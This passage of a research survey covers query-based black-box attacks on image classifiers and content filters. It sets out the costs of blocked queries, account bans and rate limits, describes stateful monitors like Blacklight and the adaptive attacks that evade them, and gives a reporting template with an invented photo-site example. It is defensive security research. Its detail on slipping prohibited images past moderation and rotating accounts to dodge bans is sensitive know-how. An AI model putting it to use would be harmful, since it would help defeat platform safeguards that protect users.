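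The table compares the three searches for a boundary that is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 positions. The last column uses the cost formula with c₀ = 1.

| Search | Average queries | Flagged | Cheapest if a flagged query costs an extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | about 5 | under 7 |
| Large steps, then small | 32 | 2 | 7 to 470 |
| Small steps only | 500 | 1 | over 470 |

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a small-step version of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach the same size of change, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the modified version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The ordinary attack is cheaper if all queries cost the same. But the modified one makes 93 fewer flagged queries and only 86 more queries overall, so it becomes cheaper once a flag adds more than about 0.92 times the basic cost of a query. If a platform restricted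 an account after seven violations, as Facebook's published rules did, the modified attack would use up 12 accounts and the ordinary one 25.

The gain is less certain for L2 attacks. On ImageNet, the stealthiest version of HopSkipJump made 1.56 times fewer flagged queries than the original but about 1,400 times more unflagged ones. By the cost formula, it is cheaper overall only if a flagged query costs roughly 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either version could be cheaper.

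*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows how unflagged queries can make up most of an attack's cost. If a platform allowed ten violations per account, an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones would lose 10 accounts to bans. But at 2,400 posts per account per day, it would need about 400 accounts to finish within a day. The paper's method divides the search interval according to the cost ratio between flagged and unflagged queries, instead of always in half, and reduces total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

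Even the stealthy attacks may be too easy to detect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

### Query limits in practice

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Their questions included how many queries an outsider could submit to the respondent's system.

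| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for attacks with fewer than 100 queries. Only two of the query-only attack papers they compared met that standard, and eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Their figures support aiming well below 100. Reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 makes it work on only another 4.8% of the systems, while an attack that needed a handful of queries might also work on many of the 15.5% that allow fewer than 100. The systems with no limit remain vulnerable to slower attacks, although their owners could easily add a limit.

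A rate limit mostly just delays an attacker. At 100 queries a day, the 328 queries that RayS needed would take four days from one account, or less than a day from four accounts. Attackers can also get around bans by switching accounts if new ones are cheap.

### Monitoring for similar queries

Attackers who improve an image step by step submit many near-copies of it, whichever account they use, and some defences look for this pattern. In the usual design, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the defence stores a summary of each query, compares every new query with the stored ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if the similarity exceeds a threshold. One such defence, Blacklight, compares queries across all accounts and reduced the success of standard attacks to 0%.

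That success didn't hold up against adaptive attacks. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can learn something from each rejection about how the monitor judges similarity. Their attacks used this information to make queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Against each of four monitors, including Blacklight, at least one attack succeeded on 99% or more of the inputs. At online services' prices, the extra queries cost between $1 and $18.

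Later monitors examine more than the similarity of two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the earlier ones it most resembles and looks for the branching pattern that a search leaves. The adaptive attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against this monitor, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against another older monitor. Monitoring has also shown promise for malware detectors. In *MalProtect* (2023), an attack that changed a program's features at random evaded detection at most about 18% of the time, whereas it usually succeeded over 60% of the time against earlier monitors.

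Ordinary users can also send similar queries, such as the thousands of nearly identical frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of camera images for each of two classifiers, and it raised false alarms on all 100 sequences for one classifier and 96 for the other. Their own monitor also checks whether the model's scores for the similar images follow a trend over time, as they do when an attacker is steering them. It caught every attack sequence in this test and raised no alarms on camera images.

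In a mixed stream of ImageNet queries, its false-alarm rate averaged 6% and reached 9% for one attack. Lee and colleagues define this rate inconsistently, once as the share of harmless queries that were flagged and once as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. Under the first definition, a service with a million harmless queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day. Li, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 0.04%, which would mean 400 false alarms a day for the same service.

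Lee and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on 20 images from each of two datasets, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their versions of the attacks may have been less effective than earlier ones. Both also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng, Fawaz and colleagues had succeeded with the same two attacks on 82% and 98% of images. Lee and colleagues also didn't test the attack from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), which Blacklight never detected. No monitor of this kind can detect an adversarial example that an attacker built entirely on a substitute model, because there are no earlier queries to compare it with.

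### A reporting template

Perfect security is rarely possible, so Evtimov and colleagues suggest judging defences by their work factor, the effort a successful attack requires. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the number of queries, the number of distinct inputs and what the interface accepts and returns. They were writing about attackers who copy a language model by training on its answers, but the same details matter for query-only adversarial attacks.

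The template below adds costs and consequences. The example is an invented filter for a photo-sharing site, and all its figures are made up.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker wants to post prohibited images and may change each colour value by up to 8/255. They see only whether the site posts or blocks an image, and can use public models as substitutes. The filter is deterministic. |
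| What counts as an attempt | A complete attack on one of 500 prohibited images. It starts with the unaltered image and stops at the first success or after 1,000 uploads. |
| Success by number of uploads | 4% after 1 upload, 7% after 10, 22% after 100 and 61% after 1,000. A white-box attack with the same images and budget succeeds on 84%. |
| Cost per query | 0.1 cents for an upload that the site posts, 20 cents for one that it blocks. |
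| Consequence of being noticed | The site suspends an account after ten blocked uploads. A new account costs $2 and allows 2,000 uploads a day. The site doesn't monitor for similar uploads. |

The filter's robust accuracy is 39% against this attacker and 16% against the white-box one. The independent-attempts formula doesn't apply to the uploads, because the attacker uses the results of earlier uploads to choose each new one.

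Suppose the full test took 250,000 uploads, of which the site blocked 140,000. It would cost $28,110, or about $92 for each of the 305 images that got through. An attacker who gave up on each image after 100 uploads might make 43,000 uploads, with 24,000 blocked, and get 110 images through at about $44 each. Uploading all 500 images once, unaltered, would cost $96 and get 20 through, at $4.80 each.

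An attacker may need many queries to get one particular image past the filter. If any image will do, relying on the filter's ordinary mistakes takes by far the fewest queries. Adversarial training could make those mistakes more common, since it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.
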